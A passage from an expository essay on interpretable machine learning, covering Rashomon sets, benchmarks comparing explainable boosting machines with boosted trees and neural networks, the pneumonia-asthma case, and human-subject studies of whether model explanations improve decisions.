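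A large Rashomon set also creates a problem for readers, because it can contain several readable models that explain the same data differently. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that different algorithms for fitting additive models led to different insights about the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) likewise notes that additive models with similar accuracy can show users considerably different curves. Suppose that, in a bank's records, older customers always have longer credit histories. One model may rely only on age and another only on credit history, and both would predict equally well. Each model describes its own calculation correctly, but the bank can't learn from either one which factor really matters.

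Rudin regards this freedom as an advantage, because an expert can pick the model that makes the most sense. The choice can matter a great deal. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary tests but differed much more on "stress tests" of how they handled unfamiliar data or particular groups of people. An expert can check readable models for such differences before anyone is harmed, but only if the expert knows which patterns are implausible.

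These objections limit the claim that an accurate readable model exists, but they weaken the advice to look for one less, because following it doesn't require assuming the search will succeed. Rudin suggests two laws to encourage the search. One would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that readable models should be the default for many high-stakes decisions, partly because software can now search the Rashomon set directly.

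### Additive models, boosted trees and neural networks

On tabular data, the main opaque competitors are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The strongest transparent alternative is usually the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which uses the same technique but limits each term in its sum to one or two inputs.

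*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models, using 20 data sets and 68,500 model runs. It found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Choosing a readable model therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, though opaque models could still be more accurate more often than not.

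A larger test suggests that they do. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets and kept 51 that they considered realistic, with between 500 and 250,000 training cases. They compared 16 models, including the EBM, boosted trees and neural networks. For most models they tried 200 random settings besides the default, and the EBM's developers supplied the range of settings to search. Careless tuning, which Rudin blames for many of the differences reported between algorithms, is therefore unlikely to explain the EBM's result.

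TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess, with a basic random forest (an average of many trees) fixed at 1,000 points. A model that leads another by d points is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a page that appears to draw on a later version of this leaderboard, lists the EBM at 1,272 points. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, leads the EBM by about 160 points and would win about 72% of their comparisons. XGBoost, an older program of the same kind, leads the EBM by 103 points and would win about 64%.

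These figures measure how often a model wins, but not by how much. A model that was better by a thousandth on every data set would have an enormous lead in Elo, even if few users noticed the difference. The ratings therefore support the claim that fully readable models are usually somewhat less accurate on tabular data, but they can't show whether the loss is large enough to matter to a hospital.

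The EBM's rating may also overstate the performance of the model that a person would read. TabArena gets its highest scores by averaging several versions of the same model. For numerical predictions, an average of additive models is another additive model, whose curves are averages of the originals. When the averaged predictions are probabilities, the combined model is no longer a sum of curves. For example, if two versions give log-odds of 0 and 4, their probabilities are 50% and 98%. The average is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1, whereas averaging the curves would give 2.

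Opaque models gain even more from being combined. Erickson and colleagues found that neural networks were the strongest single type of model on average, but only after they averaged several versions of each. An ensemble of all the types did better still. Pretrained "foundation" models for tables, which are also opaque, did best on small data sets, where Rudin's argument should be strongest, and often needed no tuning.

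Billa and colleagues compared only readable models, but on far more data sets, 137 for predicting numbers and 79 for yes-or-no questions. EBMs did best on both. For numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models. For yes-or-no questions, most methods' results overlapped so much that the team found no stable ranking below the EBM. By the rule of thumb above, this overlap makes large Rashomon sets more plausible for yes-or-no questions, such as Rudin's examples on re-arrest and credit. The evidence is indirect, though, because the methods still differed on individual data sets.

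Interactions between inputs explain part of the difference in performance between methods. An earlier study found that another additive model could beat EBMs. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the study's settings, which kept the EBM from using terms for pairs of inputs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose accuracy when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs, but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly when the data set is small.

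Whether a loss of performance matters depends on the use. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by David Hand in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose that always guessing the most common answer is wrong 30% of the time, a complex model 10% and a simple one 12%. The simple model achieves 90% of the complex model's improvement over guessing, but makes 20% more mistakes. *General Pitfalls* recommends a complex model only when the gain is both statistically significant and relevant in practice. In a program that screens a million people, the simple model would make 20,000 more mistakes, which would usually be relevant.

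### Costs across four fields

The table gives results for tabular data, images, signal recovery and language. Its last column matters as much as the loss in performance, because the designs differ greatly in how much of the computation they make readable.

| Field | Design | Performance against opaque models | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data | EBM | Loses about 72% of comparisons with LightGBM | The whole model, as curves and two-way tables |
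| Images | Concept bottleneck, birds | Error higher by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points | The step from concepts to species |
| Images | Concept bottleneck, knee X-rays | Error slightly lower | Ten concept scores |
| Images | ProtoPNet, birds | From 3.5 points less accurate to slightly more accurate | Matched image patches and how their scores add up |
| Signal recovery | KalmanNet | About 1/700 of a recurrent network's squared error | Everything except how the network chooses the gain |
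| Language | Steerling-8B | 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against an average of 57.8% for models trained with more compute | The last step, from concepts to words |
| Language | Weight-sparse transformer | Equal ability for 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Small circuits, found by pruning |

These rows can't be put on one scale because 160 Elo points have no equivalent in percentage points of error in bird classification, and because each figure depends on the opaque model used for comparison.

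Measures of transparency are also hard to compare. Circuit size and concept accuracy do not measure whether people understand the model, which researchers can test only with human participants.

The table does suggest, however, that transparency reduces performance least where people can already describe most of the problem. Engineers have equations for a moving vehicle, and doctors had a good list of signs of arthritis. For birds, the list of attributes left out some of what distinguishes the species, and for general text nobody has a complete list of concepts. Making language models transparent therefore reduces their performance and achieves less transparency than in the other cases. Better design can reduce the performance loss, but it can't supply information that the named concepts lack.

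### An error that a readable model exposed

The best-known success for transparency comes from a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted the model, an additive one with terms for pairs of variables, to the records of 14,199 patients. Hospitals could use such a model to decide whom to admit. One of the model's terms lowered the predicted risk of death for patients with asthma.

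The pattern was real because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively, which improved their chances of survival. A hospital that followed the model might have sent these patients home without the care that had protected them. Because the model was a sum of terms, the team could find the asthma term by reading the model and correct it without retraining the rest.

An accuracy test would not have caught the problem, since the test patients had received the same special care. Analyzing an opaque network could have caught it only if someone had thought to vary the asthma input and look at the result. With an additive model, a doctor can go through every term, including those nobody suspected. This advantage shrinks as the number of terms grows, and it depends on the reader knowing that asthma is dangerous.

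### Can people use what they see?

The pneumonia team had expertise and time, but many users have to judge one prediction after another. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this situation in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions.

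The versions made essentially the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from what they saw. Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were better at anticipating its output, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them.

The model badly mispriced some unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that participants who could see the model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting these errors than participants who saw only its predictions. The researchers suspect information overload, in which people busy with the calculation pay less attention to the unusual apartment.

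This is strong evidence that displaying a simple model's weights doesn't automatically help people supervise it. The "opaque" version was the same linear model with its weights hidden, so the study didn't compare a simple model with a deep network. The participants were members of the public, not estate agents. An expert who studies the weights once, before anyone uses the model, may still find faults that a hurried user would miss, as the pneumonia team did.

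Professional training doesn't by itself ensure that people interpret models correctly. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools, one that displays additive models like the EBM and one that computes SHAP values. They observed and interviewed 11 people and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This is a problem for transparent models as well as for explanations of existing ones, because an additive model's curves help only people who read them correctly.

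### Tests of prototype explanations

In *HIVE*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 participants. Three were transparent designs: the prototype network ProtoPNet, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and a network that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The fourth, GradCAM, analyzes an existing network and produces heat maps.

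In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore carried some useful information, but not enough for people to rely on.

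For the prototype networks, the researchers also asked people to rate how similar the matched image patches looked, and the ratings often disagreed with the network's scores. Hoffmann and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by altering photographs. This result shows that ordinary users encounter this mismatch even when the photographs are unaltered.

### Do people make better decisions?

Predicting what a model will do and judging its answers are useful only if they improve decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People and the system together did better than either alone, but adding explanations didn't increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

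More recently, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and similarly found that explanations had no significant effect on their joint performance. Most such experiments add explanations to an existing model, so they are weaker evidence about transparent designs. A concept bottleneck, for instance, lets a doctor correct a concept, which a heat map doesn't allow. How much real doctors would gain from this depends on how often they correct the right concept.

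People value explanations even when these do little to improve their judgement. On average, participants in the image study would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate, and they required the larger margin when more was at stake.
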